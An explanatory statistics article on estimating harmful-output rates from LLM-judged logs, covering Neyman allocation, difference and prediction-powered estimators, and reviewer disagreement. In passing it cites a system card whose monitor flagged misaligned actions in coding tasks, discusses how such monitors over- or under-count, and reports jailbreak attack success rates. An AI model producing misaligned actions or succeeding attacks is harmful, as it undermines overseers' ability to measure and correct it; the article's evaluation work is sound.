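# Neyman Allocation of Human Audits for Estimating Harmful-Output Rates from LLM-Judged Logs

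## What a judge-graded log can and cannot tell

Neyman allocation is a rule from survey statistics for dividing a fixed number of measurements among the parts of a population. Each part receives measurements in proportion to its size multiplied by how much the measured quantity varies within it. The Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman derived the rule for surveys of people in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (1934). It is now also used to estimate how often an AI model produces harmful outputs. The model produces far more outputs than people can read, so a second model grades all of them. People can check a small part of the grading, and the rule helps decide which part.

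A *log* is a complete, fixed set of recorded outputs. The *judge*, a large language model (LLM) or a smaller classifier, takes each output with written grading instructions and returns a verdict of harmful or harmless, sometimes with a score. Outputs that the judge grades as harmful are *flagged*, and the others are *unflagged*. The *human label* is the verdict of the human review procedure, and it counts as the truth for the estimate. The quantity to estimate is the *harm rate*, the share of outputs in the log that would receive a harmful human label if people reviewed every one.

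Cost is the main reason for using a judge. Merad, Martinon and Raki estimate in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) that expert review in fields such as healthcare and law costs several dollars per item, while a call to an LLM judge costs cents. Recent safety studies show the resulting imbalance between judge grades and human labels. In *RedVox* (2026), a test of speech models in several languages, GPT-5.5 graded more than 62,000 items. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a Claude model graded every response on whether it declined the request and whether it gave usable harmful content, while a person labelled 185 responses.

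AI companies work in much the same way. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with its new model and its previous one, and an automated monitor graded each result for misaligned behaviour on a severity scale from 0 to 4. The new model received 34 flags at severity 3 or higher, and the old one received 73. OpenAI describes this as 53% fewer severity-3 actions, but the numbers are counts of the monitor's flags. OpenAI also notes that the monitor has only ever assigned its top severity level in synthetic tests or as a false positive.

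Researchers often treat the flagged outputs as the harmful ones. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) traces the wide adoption of LLM judges to two 2023 works, MT-Bench and G-Eval, and finds that researchers routinely report raw judge scores without correcting them or stating their uncertainty. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that researchers who do try to correct the scores mostly use rules of thumb, such as combining the verdicts from several differently worded prompts.

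### An example log

The calculations throughout use an invented log of 100,000 outputs, divided by topic (A or B) and then by the judge's verdict.

| Part of the log | Outputs | Share of the log | Share truly harmful | Harmful outputs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Topic A, flagged | 4,000 | 4% | 80% | 3,200 |
| Topic A, unflagged | 76,000 | 76% | 0.2% | 152 |
| Topic B, flagged | 2,000 | 2% | 30% | 600 |
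| Topic B, unflagged | 18,000 | 18% | 3% | 540 |
| Whole log | 100,000 | 100% | 4.49% | 4,492 |

In a real audit, the auditor knows the number of outputs in each part, because the judge has graded everything, but would need human labels to learn the values in the last two columns.

The judge flagged 6,000 outputs, so a report based on its verdicts alone would give a harm rate of 6.00%. The true rate is 4.49%. The judge flagged 2,200 harmless outputs (800 in topic A and 1,400 in topic B) and passed 692 harmful ones (152 in topic A and 540 in topic B). These false positives and false negatives partly cancel, leaving the judge's count 1,508 too high. Topic B accounts for two thirds of the errors, though it makes up only a fifth of the log.

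### Why counting flags gives the wrong rate

The count would be right if the false positives and false negatives happened to be equal in number. Nothing makes them equal. Write $\theta$ for the true harm rate, $q_1$ for the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags (its *sensitivity*) and $q_0$ for the share of harmless outputs that it passes (its *specificity*). The share of the log that the judge flags is, on average,

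$$p = \theta\, q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0).$$

The first term comes from harmful outputs that the judge caught, and the second comes from harmless outputs that it flagged by mistake. In the example log, $q_1$ is 84.6% and $q_0$ is 97.7%, so the two terms are 3.80% and 2.20%, which add up to 6.00%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, rearrange this expression to show which way the error goes. For an imperfect judge there is a single true rate at which the two kinds of mistake balance:

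$$\theta_0 = \frac{1-q_0}{(1-q_0)+(1-q_1)}.$$

The raw count is too high when the true harm rate is below $\theta_0$ and too low when it is above. For the judge in the example log, $\theta_0$ is about 13%. With the same error rates, this judge would flag 3.1% of outputs if the true rate were 1%, and 27% if it were 30%. The size of the error therefore depends on the harm rate the auditor is trying to estimate, so a judge whose counts were accurate on last year's model may be quite inaccurate on a safer one.

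Harmful outputs are usually rare, which tends to put a log below the balance point. When almost everything is harmless, even a small false-positive rate produces many flags. A monitor that wrongly flagged one harmless task in 2,000 would raise about 27 flags over OpenAI's 54,218 tasks, close to the 34 that the new model received. (This is arithmetic, not an estimate of that monitor's error rate. OpenAI describes four of the flagged cases in some detail, but four illustrations do not give a rate.)

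A judge can also be too lenient. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed et al., 2025) reports LLM judges that recognised over 96% of valid outputs but under 25% of invalid ones. Without human labels, an auditor cannot tell whether a judge is too strict or too lenient. On R-Judge, a public set of 568 conversations with expert safety labels, Merad and colleagues found that their judge called about 65.5% of the conversations risky, compared with about 52.5% for the experts.

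Grading more outputs measures how often the judge flags things more exactly, but it does not bring that rate closer to the true rate of harmful outputs. The number of outputs does not appear in the formula for $p$. Suppose an analyst treats the 100,000 verdicts in the example log as survey answers and calculates the usual 95% margin of error. The estimate is 6.00%, plus or minus 0.15 percentage points. With ten million outputs of the same make-up, the margin would shrink to 0.015 points, but the estimate would still be 6.00%. The true rate of 4.49% lies outside both ranges.

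A quick check of the judge can miss the problem too. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports what it calls a lightweight check, in which people reviewed 100 randomly chosen judged outputs to see whether the labels fitted the grading instructions. In the example log, a sample of that size would contain about three judging errors on average. The reviewers would see about 97% agreement and might well be satisfied, although the judge's harmful-output rate is a third too high. Agreement would be high mostly because so many of the outputs are plainly harmless.

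Having people read only the flagged outputs and remove the false positives also saves work, but it underestimates the harmful-output rate. If they read all 6,000, they would confirm 3,800 harmful outputs and report 3.80%, missing the 692 among the unflagged.

### What a random sample adds

An *audit* here means drawing a random sample of outputs and having humans label them. The simplest version is *simple random sampling*, in which every output in the log has the same chance of selection and the auditor reports the share of the sample labelled harmful.

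One such sample will rarely give exactly 4.49%. Repeated samples from the same log would give different estimates, but their average over all possible draws is the true rate, which makes the estimate *unbiased*. Neyman called an estimate "biased" if its average in repeated samples is off by some fixed amount, so that its user commits a systematic error. The judge's 6.00% has a bias of 1.51 percentage points, which repeated sampling would not remove.

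*Variance* measures how widely results scatter. It is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the *standard deviation*. For a yes-or-no quantity such as harmfulness, with a share $\theta$ of yeses, the variance is $\theta(1-\theta)$. It is greatest, at 0.25, when half the outputs are harmful, and it approaches zero when nearly all of them are alike. In the whole example log it is 0.0449 × 0.9551, or about 0.043. The average of $n$ randomly drawn labels has a variance about $n$ times smaller. The square root of that variance is the *standard error*, the typical distance between an estimate and the truth due to random sampling.

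For 1,000 human labels, the standard error is about 0.65 percentage points. About 95 audits in 100 would give an estimate within two standard errors of the true rate, or between roughly 3.2% and 5.8%. An auditor starts from the estimate instead and reports a *confidence interval*, a range around it built by a method that includes the true rate in a stated share of repeated audits. The judge's 6.00% is outside the 3.2% to 5.8% range, even though it is based on 100 times as many verdicts.

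A standard error of 0.65 points is still large beside a rate of 4.49%, and halving it by enlarging the random sample would take four times as many labels. It also matters which outputs are labeled. Of 1,000 outputs drawn at random from the example log, about 760 would come from the unflagged part of topic A, where the reviewers would find one or two harmful outputs. About 20 would come from the flagged part of topic B, where the judge's verdict is least trustworthy.

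The remedy is to divide the log first. A *stratum* (plural *strata*) is one of the non-overlapping groups into which the auditor divides the log before sampling, and the four rows of the table can serve as strata. The auditor draws a separate random sample from each and may sample some far more heavily than others, as long as the estimate takes account of it. Say people read 250 outputs from each row. The plain average of the 1,000 labels would come out near 28%, which describes the sample and not the log. If instead the auditor multiplies each stratum's average label by that stratum's share of the log and adds up the results, the expected value is

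$$0.04 \times 0.80 + 0.76 \times 0.002 + 0.02 \times 0.30 + 0.18 \times 0.03 = 0.0449,$$

which is the true rate.

Many published audits sample outputs unevenly but do not weight the results to correct for it. For *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two raters labelled 240 responses, chosen to include extra cases on which automatic judges disagreed. This selection made sense for testing the judges, but the paper warns that the proportions in the set do not estimate how often attacks succeeded. To estimate a rate from such a set as well, one would need to draw it at random, with a known chance of selecting each output. That chance is the output's *inclusion probability*.

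### From census districts to LLM judges

Statisticians were slow to accept that samples should be chosen at random. By the 1920s they widely agreed that a sample could represent a population, but not on how to choose one. A commission of the International Statistical Institute recommended two methods: random sampling, and *purposive selection*, in which the investigator picks groups whose known averages match those of the country. Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani used purposive selection to decide which records to keep when Italy was about to discard those of its 1921 census. *Reconsidering Neyman on Experimentation and Sampling* (Fienberg and Tanur, 1995) reports that they kept 29 of 214 districts, matched to the whole country on seven characteristics, and then found that the sample differed substantially from the country on others.

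Neyman discussed this case before the Royal Statistical Society in June 1934. He argued that purposive selection works only if the known characteristic (the "control") is related to the unknown one in a particular way, and Gini and Galvani's own data did not show that relation. Random sampling within strata does not require this assumption. The estimate is valid "whatever the properties of single strata", as long as the sample includes every stratum. Statisticians now call this kind of argument *design-based* because it relies on the random draw rather than on a belief about the population. An LLM judge's verdict is a control in Neyman's sense. It is cheap and available for every output, but its relation to the human label should not be assumed.

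Arthur Bowley, the leading British authority on sampling, had considered only *proportional allocation*, in which each stratum's share of the sample equals its share of the population. Neyman showed that, for a fixed total sample size, the variance of the estimate is smallest when the number drawn from each stratum is proportional to the stratum's size times its standard deviation. He had used the idea in a survey of the Polish working class, where some districts had many workers and others almost none. He also warned that a mistaken adjustment can give a less precise estimate than proportional allocation.

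The Russian statistician Alexander Tchouproff had derived the same rule in 1923, but Neyman's paper does not credit him. Fienberg and Tanur are inclined to call this an oversight. They think Neyman had more influence because he gave a procedure that people running surveys could follow, while Tchouproff's papers were abstract and far from any application. According to *Sample survey theory and methods*, official statisticians and social researchers then adopted the design-based approach almost universally.

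Machine learning researchers approached the same problem through prediction. In 2023 Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced *prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which averages many easily obtained predictions and corrects the result with a small labelled sample. The method suited LLM judges, which were spreading that same year and supply such predictions in bulk. The software library that Merad and colleagues published in 2026 uses PPI to combine judge verdicts with human labels and offers Neyman allocation as one way to choose which items people label.

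An auditor with the example log faces Neyman's problem, but also has a fallible verdict from the LLM judge on every output. With 1,000 human labels available, the auditor must decide which of the 100,000 outputs people should read and what the auditor can then claim about the harm rate.

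## Choosing the rate, the unit and the standard of truth

Before using any of the 1,000 human labels, the auditor must decide what the reported percentage is a percentage of and whose judgement of harm counts. Either choice can change the result by more than the audit's margin of error.

### This log, new prompts, or what people saw

The narrowest target is the harm rate of the log, which is 4.49% in the example. This rate is fixed, so no sampling uncertainty would remain if people labelled all 100,000 outputs. It covers only the prompts that users sent during that period.

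Readers of an audit often want to know something broader, such as how often the model would produce harmful output on new prompts of the same kind. For that question, the log is a sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from an unseen, infinitely large "super-population" of questions. NIST's *New Report* (2026), a summary of a publication by the US standards institute, similarly distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider universe of similar ones. Claims about the wider universe need wider intervals, so two models can differ clearly on the fixed set without differing clearly across the universe.

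When the log is large and the labels are few, estimating the long-run rate is almost as precise as estimating the log's own rate. If the 100,000 outputs were independent draws from the wider universe, the log's rate would typically lie about 0.07 percentage points from the long-run rate. Adding that uncertainty leaves the standard error for 1,000 labels at about 0.65 points. It is much harder to be sure that new prompts will be of the same kind as those in the log, because a random sample of last month's log cannot show the effect of later changes in the users or the product.

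Tests made of difficult prompts have the same limitation. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an automated grader found 92% of a new GPT-5 model's responses acceptable on more than 1,000 challenging mental-health conversations. OpenAI chose the conversations because they were likely to draw bad responses, and it warns that error rates on them, here 8%, do not represent average traffic.

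A deployer may care most about what reached people, which means weighting each output by how often someone saw it. The image-sharing platform Pinterest has measured user posts this way every day for over a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, define *prevalence* as the share of a day's views that went to content breaking a given policy:

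$$\theta_{\text{views}} = \frac{\sum_j C_j Y_j}{\sum_j C_j}.$$

Here $C_j$ is the number of views of item $j$, and $Y_j$ is 1 if the item breaks the policy and 0 otherwise. If every item has one view, this is the ordinary harm rate.

Weighting outputs by views can change the harmful-output rate a lot. Suppose the deployer of the model in the example log had blocked every flagged output, and one user saw each of the others. Users would have seen 94,000 outputs, of which 692 were harmful, a rate of 0.74%. The rate across all the model's outputs would still be 4.49%. If instead the deployer had blocked nothing and each output had one view, except for one harmful output with 10,000, the rate by views would be 13.2%.

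To estimate a rate weighted by views, the auditor can draw views at random instead of outputs. An output with ten views is then ten times as likely to be drawn as an output with one, and the plain average of the labels estimates that rate. Pinterest's engineers also multiply the views by a risk score from existing safety models, so that suspicious items are drawn more often. An item with twice the score then counts half as much in the estimate, which corrects for the oversampling. In three policy areas, using the score raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 for the same number of labels.

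Pinterest uses an LLM to label the daily sample, and people check a random subset of its labels. The reweighting corrects for the uneven selection but not for the LLM's mistakes. Weighting by views also makes the estimate less stable. Dobi and colleagues warn that when violations are very rare, a few heavily viewed items can dominate a day's result.

### Responses, prompts or conversations

In the example log, each response counts once. An auditor could instead count prompts, conversations or users, and the rates may differ several-fold. OpenAI estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of ChatGPT messages but among 0.07% of users active in a given week. The user rate is higher because a user counts if any one of their many messages qualifies. These figures describe users in distress, not harmful outputs, but the same arithmetic applies.

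Safety tests often ask a model the same thing several times and count the prompt as a failure if any answer is harmful. That rate grows with the number of tries. If every answer has the same independent chance $p$ of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in $N$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If every response had the same independent chance $p$ = 4.49% of being harmful, a prompt tried ten times would have a 37% chance of producing at least one harmful response. Real prompts are not all equally risky, so the rate per response does not determine the rate per prompt. Suppose the example log came from 10,000 prompts with ten responses each. Its 4,492 harmful outputs could come from as few as 450 prompts or as many as 4,492, so the share of prompts with any harmful response in ten tries could be anything from 4.5% to 44.9%.

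*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) reports that researchers have compared the two kinds of rate as if they were the same. One published study reported that its new method of attacking a model succeeded on 89% of prompts, against 31% for an older method, but the new method had 392 tries per prompt and the older one had a single try. In the paper's own experiment on Llama 2 chat models, the success rate per answer stayed at around 20% over most of the range as the models' answers became more random, while the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 tries rose.

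The rate per response describes a user who asks once, and the rate over many tries describes an attacker who can keep going. A reader usually cannot convert one into the other. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the example of Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, which counted 4 failures among 328 prompts with five responses to each. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count as a failure, anywhere from 4 to 20 of the 1,640 responses could have been harmful. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on testing models with attacks, advises researchers always to state the counting rule next to the rate.

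### Several responses to one prompt

Responses to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. If one is harmful, the next is more likely to be harmful too, so ten labels from one prompt carry less information than ten labels from ten prompts. The survey statistician Leslie Kish measured the loss with the *design effect*, the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance of an estimate. For groups of equal size it is

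$$D = 1+(m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of responses per group and $\rho$ is the *intraclass correlation*. This is 0 if responses in a group are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they are all the same. With ten responses per prompt and $\rho$ of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. A thousand labels are then worth only about 270 independent ones, and the standard error in the example rises from 0.65 to 1.26 points.

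The standard error needs to be adjusted for grouping if the auditor draws whole groups, for instance by picking 100 prompts at random and having people label all ten responses to each. The same adjustment is needed if someone uses a test with that structure to predict behaviour on new prompts. Miller compared standard errors with and without this adjustment on real test results. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the adjusted standard error was three times as large.

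The design effect does not apply if the auditor draws single responses at random from a fixed log and reports the rate for that log. The variance of the estimate then depends on how many outputs are harmful, not on which prompts they came from. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites work by the economist Alberto Abadie and colleagues to explain that the need to adjust depends on how the sample was drawn, not on correlation alone. Clustering also adds little error to an estimate for new prompts if the labels are spread thinly over a large log. With 10,000 prompts of ten responses each and the same $\rho$, the standard error for new prompts would be about 0.66 points.

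Drawing whole groups may still make sense, because a reviewer who has read a long conversation can label all ten of its responses with little extra effort. Merad and colleagues note that reviewers often label a whole group at once. Their library then treats each group's average as one observation, because treating the members as independent would understate the variance. With a design effect of 3.7, drawing whole conversations is worthwhile only if it cuts the cost per label to less than about 27% of the cost when responses are drawn individually.

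### Defining harm and hiding the judge's verdict

Reviewers need a written rubric that defines harm and covers borderline cases. The auditor should finish it before drawing the sample. Otherwise early and late labels may measure different things.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies of attacks on models seldom state what counts as success. They examined ten prompts that an earlier study had classed as breaking OpenAI's rules on political activity. They judged that answering would clearly break the rules for one prompt and clearly not for two, and that the other seven were borderline. A model that answered all ten would have a harm rate of 10% or 80%, depending on whether the borderline answers were counted as harmful.

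A clear definition may also leave out harms that matter. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) asked whether a response "complies with a malicious intent". Under that rule, dangerous medical advice to a well-meaning user would not count as harmful.

Reviewers should not see the judge's verdict before they decide. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people tag quotations from community discussions with themes, some with suggestions from an LLM and some without. Without suggestions, the majority of five annotators chose 40% of the tags that GPT-4 had proposed. With suggestions, the share was 81% to 87%, and telling people that the suggestions came from an AI did not prevent this. When the researchers used the assisted labels as the truth, GPT-4's score on a scale from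 0 to 1 rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its tags were the same. The suggestions also did not make the annotators faster.

Those annotators were non-specialists assigning subjective tags rather than safety labels, so the effect may be smaller in a safety audit. Even a much smaller effect would matter, because audits are meant to find the judge's mistakes. If reviewers in the example accepted half of the judge's wrong verdicts, the expected estimate would be 5.25%, halfway between the true rate and the judge's 6.00%.

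Some recent studies hide the verdict from reviewers. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of mental-health safety, reviewers worked independently and did not know the LLM's predictions. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of how well texts reveal traits of the speaker, annotators saw the model's output only after making their first judgement, and an expert later reviewed a set of cases chosen mainly for disagreement. Rechecking disagreements catches human slips, but an audit that rechecks only disagreements with the judge will miss the mistakes that the reviewer and the judge share. It is safer to choose cases for a second look without using the verdict. The auditor should also shuffle the strata together, because a batch of only flagged outputs reveals the verdict.

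### Reviewer error and disagreement

No allocation of labels corrects reviewers' mistakes. Suppose reviewers catch every harmful output in the example log but also mark 1 in 100 harmless ones as harmful. There are 95,508 harmless outputs, so a full review would produce about 955 false labels. These would add 0.96 percentage points to the true rate of 4.49%, so the audit's average estimate would be 5.45%. If reviewers instead missed 1 in 100 harmful outputs and made no other mistakes, the average estimate would be only 0.04 points below the true rate.

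Most of the false labels come from the unflagged part of topic A because it is so large. Reviewers there would mark 1.2% of outputs as harmful when the true share is 0.2%. Reading more outputs would make the 1.2% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 0.2%. Dobi and colleagues similarly conclude that, for Pinterest's LLM labels, a larger sample does not help if the problem is the quality of the decisions.

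A common remedy is to have several people label each output independently and settle disagreements by majority vote or by *adjudication*, in which a more senior reviewer decides. Pinterest checks its LLM's results against the majority of three human labels. If three reviewers each made the 1-in-100 mistake independently, the majority would make it about 3 times in 10,000, and the error in the example would shrink from 0.96 points to 0.03. But reviewers' mistakes are often not independent; for example, they may all misread an unclear rule the same way.

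Reviewers can also agree on most outputs and still give quite different rates. Mishra and colleagues had two people label the same 1,050 pairs of prompts and responses. They agreed on 92.6%, but one marked 161 as harmful (15.3%) and the other 103 (9.8%). The gap of 5.5 percentage points is more than five times the standard error for a sample of that size. These counts imply that 93 pairs were marked harmful by both people and 171 by at least one, so the rate would be 8.9% if both had to agree and 16.3% if one were enough.

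*Cohen's kappa* accounts for the large share of harmless pairs by measuring agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance level. These two reviewers had a kappa of 0.66. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reported a kappa of 0.55, and 27.5% of its prompts received a different harmful-or-harmless label from the one in the original dataset. The study selected prompts that a strong safety classifier got wrong, so its results are evidence about hard cases rather than a typical log. But an audit that concentrates its labels where the judge is unreliable will contain many such cases.

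Experts also disagree. OpenAI reports that clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether responses about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance were desirable. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports worse agreement among three psychiatrists, who rated 360 AI responses on eight five-point scales after a 90-minute session to align their standards. Depending on the scale, differences between the responses accounted for only 9% to 30% of the variation in a single psychiatrist's ratings. Ratings varied most for responses about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, and least for those about ADHD.

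Much of this disagreement was systematic. On the scale for professional boundaries, one psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, explaining in an interview that a high mark required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI. Another thought it enough for the response to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues conclude that such differences are matters of principle and that averaging them produces a standard nobody holds. Three people rating on fine scales cannot show how often this happens with yes-or-no labels. In cases like this one, though, a rubric can state whether the reminder is required, so that readers know what the rate measures, even if it cannot settle which psychiatrist is right.

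Replacing the reviewers with more LLMs would not avoid disagreement. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that pairs of LLMs gave conflicting safety labels to 10–20% of samples from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset.

Assigning outputs to reviewers at random at least keeps differences between reviewers from distorting the comparison between strata. If one person labelled all of topic A and another all of topic B, a difference between the two people would look like a difference between the topics. Having two people label a random part of the sample also shows how much the rate depends on the reviewer. When the two reviewers' rates are as far apart as 9.8% and 15.3%, the auditor should report both, because the confidence interval covers only sampling error.

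## Correcting the judge's count with a random sample of human labels

The judge has graded every output in the log, so the auditor knows the judge's count exactly and needs to estimate only the error in it. A random sample of human labels can estimate this error, just as it can estimate the harm rate directly. The error estimate is often more precise than the direct estimate because reviewers and the judge agree on most outputs.

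### One sample from the whole log

For output $i$, let $y_i$ be the human label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and $f_i$ the judge's verdict (1 for flagged, 0 for unflagged). The *residual* is $e_i = y_i - f_i$, which is −1 for a false positive, +1 for a false negative and 0 when the judge and the human agree. The average residual over the log is the true rate minus the judge's rate. In the example log it is (692 − 2,200) / 100,000, or −1.51 percentage points.

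The auditor cannot calculate that average without labelling everything, but can estimate it from a simple random sample. Adding the sample's average residual to the judge's rate gives the *difference estimator*:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in s}(y_i - f_i).$$

Here $N$ is the number of outputs in the log, $s$ is the sample and $n$ is the number of labels. Suppose we draw 1,000 outputs from the example log. The judge flagged 62 of them, and reviewers find 40 of those harmful. Reviewers also find 7 harmful outputs among the 938 unflagged ones. The sample therefore has 22 false positives and 7 false negatives. Its average residual is (7 − 22) / 1,000, or −1.5 percentage points, so the estimate is 6.0% − 1.5% = 4.5%.

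The proof that this estimator is unbiased takes only a few lines, and it covers unequal chances of selection as well. Let $\pi_i$ be the inclusion probability of output $i$, and let $I_i$ be 1 if the auditor draws that output and 0 if not. The general form divides each sampled residual by its inclusion probability:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{I_i}{\pi_i}(y_i - f_i)\right].$$

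With equal chances, $\pi_i$ is $n/N$ and this becomes the first formula. The labels and verdicts are fixed numbers, and only the $I_i$ change from one draw to the next. Their expected values are the $\pi_i$, so

$$E(\hat\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i}(y_i - f_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i = \theta.$$

The verdicts cancel, so the result holds for any judge. Dagdoug and Haziza (2026), in *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling*, give the same argument for predictions of any kind. Survey statisticians call such methods *model-assisted*. The predictions can make the estimate more precise, but the estimate is valid because the sample is drawn at random.

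A bad judge makes the estimate less precise. The judge's average over the log is a known constant, so all of the variance comes from the residuals. For a simple random sample, Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, gives it as

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) = \left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)\frac{S_e^2}{n},$$

where $S_e^2$ is the variance of the residuals over the whole log (with $N-1$ in the denominator). In the example log the judge is wrong on 2,892 outputs, so the average squared residual is 0.0289. Subtracting the square of the mean residual leaves a variance of 0.0287. With 1,000 labels the standard error is then 0.536 percentage points, compared with 0.655 for the human labels alone. If the judge had flagged outputs by tossing a coin, the estimate would still be unbiased, but its standard error would be 1.71 points.

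The factor $1-n/N$ is the *finite-population correction*. It accounts for labelled outputs no longer being uncertain, and it reaches zero when people have labelled the whole log. With 1,000 labels out of 100,000 outputs, it only lowers the standard error from 0.536 to 0.533. It matters more in small strata, and if people label 1,000 of the 2,000 flagged outputs in topic B, it halves the variance there. The standard errors below omit it unless stated otherwise.

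### A separate sample in each stratum

When the auditor samples each stratum separately, the correction also has to be separate. Let $W_h$ be stratum $h$'s share of the log, $\bar f_h$ the judge's average over the whole stratum, and $\bar e_{s_h}$ the average residual among its $n_h$ labelled outputs. The stratified difference estimator is

$$\hat\theta = \sum_h W_h\left(\bar f_h + \bar e_{s_h}\right).$$

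Each bracket is the difference estimator for one stratum, so it is unbiased for that stratum's harm rate. The weighted sum is therefore unbiased for the log. The samples are independent, so their variances add up:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) = \sum_h W_h^2\left(1-\frac{n_h}{N_h}\right)\frac{S_{e,h}^2}{n_h},$$

where $N_h$ is the number of outputs in the stratum and $S_{e,h}^2$ is the variance of the residuals within it.

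In *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*, Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026) derived the corresponding result for randomised trials in which an LLM scores all the essays and people score some of them. They found that good strata group essays on which the LLM makes similar errors, whether or not people would give those essays similar scores. For example, if the LLM scored every essay in a stratum exactly half a point too high, the residuals there would not vary, and one human score would be enough to correct the whole stratum.

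The formula holds for any fixed numbers of labels $n_h$, as long as each stratum gets at least one. Estimating the variance requires at least two per stratum. Neyman's rule is a method for choosing these numbers.

### How much weight to give the judge

The difference estimator takes each flag at full value and then corrects it. It can also be written as the average human label in the sample, $\bar y_s$, plus an adjustment for having drawn too many or too few flagged outputs. In that form one can reduce the adjustment by a weight $\lambda$:

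$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar y_s + \lambda\left(\bar f - \bar f_s\right),$$

where $\bar f$ is the judge's average over the log and $\bar f_s$ its average over the sample. With a weight of 1 this is the difference estimator, and with a weight of 0 it is the average human label. Any weight fixed in advance gives an unbiased estimate, because in repeated samples $\bar f_s$ averages out to $\bar f$.

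The variance is smallest at

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(y,f)}{\operatorname{Var}(f)}.$$

For a yes-or-no verdict, the best weight is the share of flagged outputs that are harmful minus the share of unflagged outputs that are harmful. In the example log these shares are 63.3% and 0.7%, so the best weight is 0.63. One extra flag in the sample corresponds to about 0.63 extra harmful outputs, so the adjustment should subtract 0.63 per extra flag rather than 1.

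| Weight on the judge | Standard error with 1,000 labels | Human labels needed for the same precision without a judge |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 (human labels alone) | 0.655 points | 1,000 |
| 1 (full correction) | 0.536 points | about 1,500 |
| 0.63 (best weight) | 0.456 points | about 2,060 |

The judge flags 6.2% of outputs in the sample described above and 6.0% of outputs in the whole log. The average human label in the sample is 4.7%. With a weight of 0.63, the estimate is 4.7% + 0.63 × (6.0% − 6.2%), or about 4.57%.

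Full correction gives a higher variance than ignoring the judge when the best weight is below one half. If unflagged outputs are rarely harmful, this happens when fewer than about half of the flags are right. In topic B, only 30% of the flags are right and the best weight is 0.27, so an auditor who sampled topic B alone and applied the full correction would get a standard error about a third larger than with human labels alone.

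At the best weight, the estimate's variance is $1-\rho^2$ times that of the average human label, where $\rho$ is the correlation between labels and verdicts. For the example log $\rho$ is 0.72, so about 485 labels combined with the judge's verdicts would be as precise as 1,000 labels alone. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns this relation into a planning rule for studies that also treat the judged outputs as a sample. To match the precision of 200 human ratings with a judge whose $\rho^2$ is 0.7, a study needs 65 human ratings if the judge grades 2,000 items. Grading more items lowers this number towards 60, but never below it.

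### One estimator, several names

Mozer shows that, for averages, prediction-powered inference (PPI) is identical to the difference estimator, which Cassel, Särndal and Wretman described in 1976. PPI++ adds the weight $\lambda$ and matches survey statisticians' *generalised regression estimator* (GREG), in which the weight is the slope of a regression of labels on predictions. Mozer writes that the PPI literature does not fully acknowledge these roots. But the original paper, *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023), says that its estimator of a mean is the difference estimator, and it extends the idea to other quantities. Mozer credits the later literature with accessible software and an explicit choice of weight.

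The one real difference is that PPI usually treats both the labelled and the unlabelled items as draws from a wider population and estimates that population's average. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) gives the proof for that setting in one line: the expected prediction plus the expected residual equals the expected answer, $E(f) + E(y-f) = E(y)$. The judge's average is then also an estimate, and it adds $\operatorname{Var}(f)/N$ to the variance when the labelled and unlabelled sets are separate. For an unlabelled set as large as the example log, this would raise the standard error from 0.533 to 0.541 points. The extra term could matter much more with a small set of judged outputs.

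In medicine and economics, the general form with inclusion probabilities is called *augmented inverse-probability weighting* (AIPW). "Inverse probability" refers to dividing by $\pi_i$, and "augmented" refers to the added predictions. Statisticians developed it for data where nobody controls which values are missing. They call it *doubly robust* because, in large samples, it gives the right answer if either of two models is correct. One model predicts the missing values, and the other predicts which values are missing.

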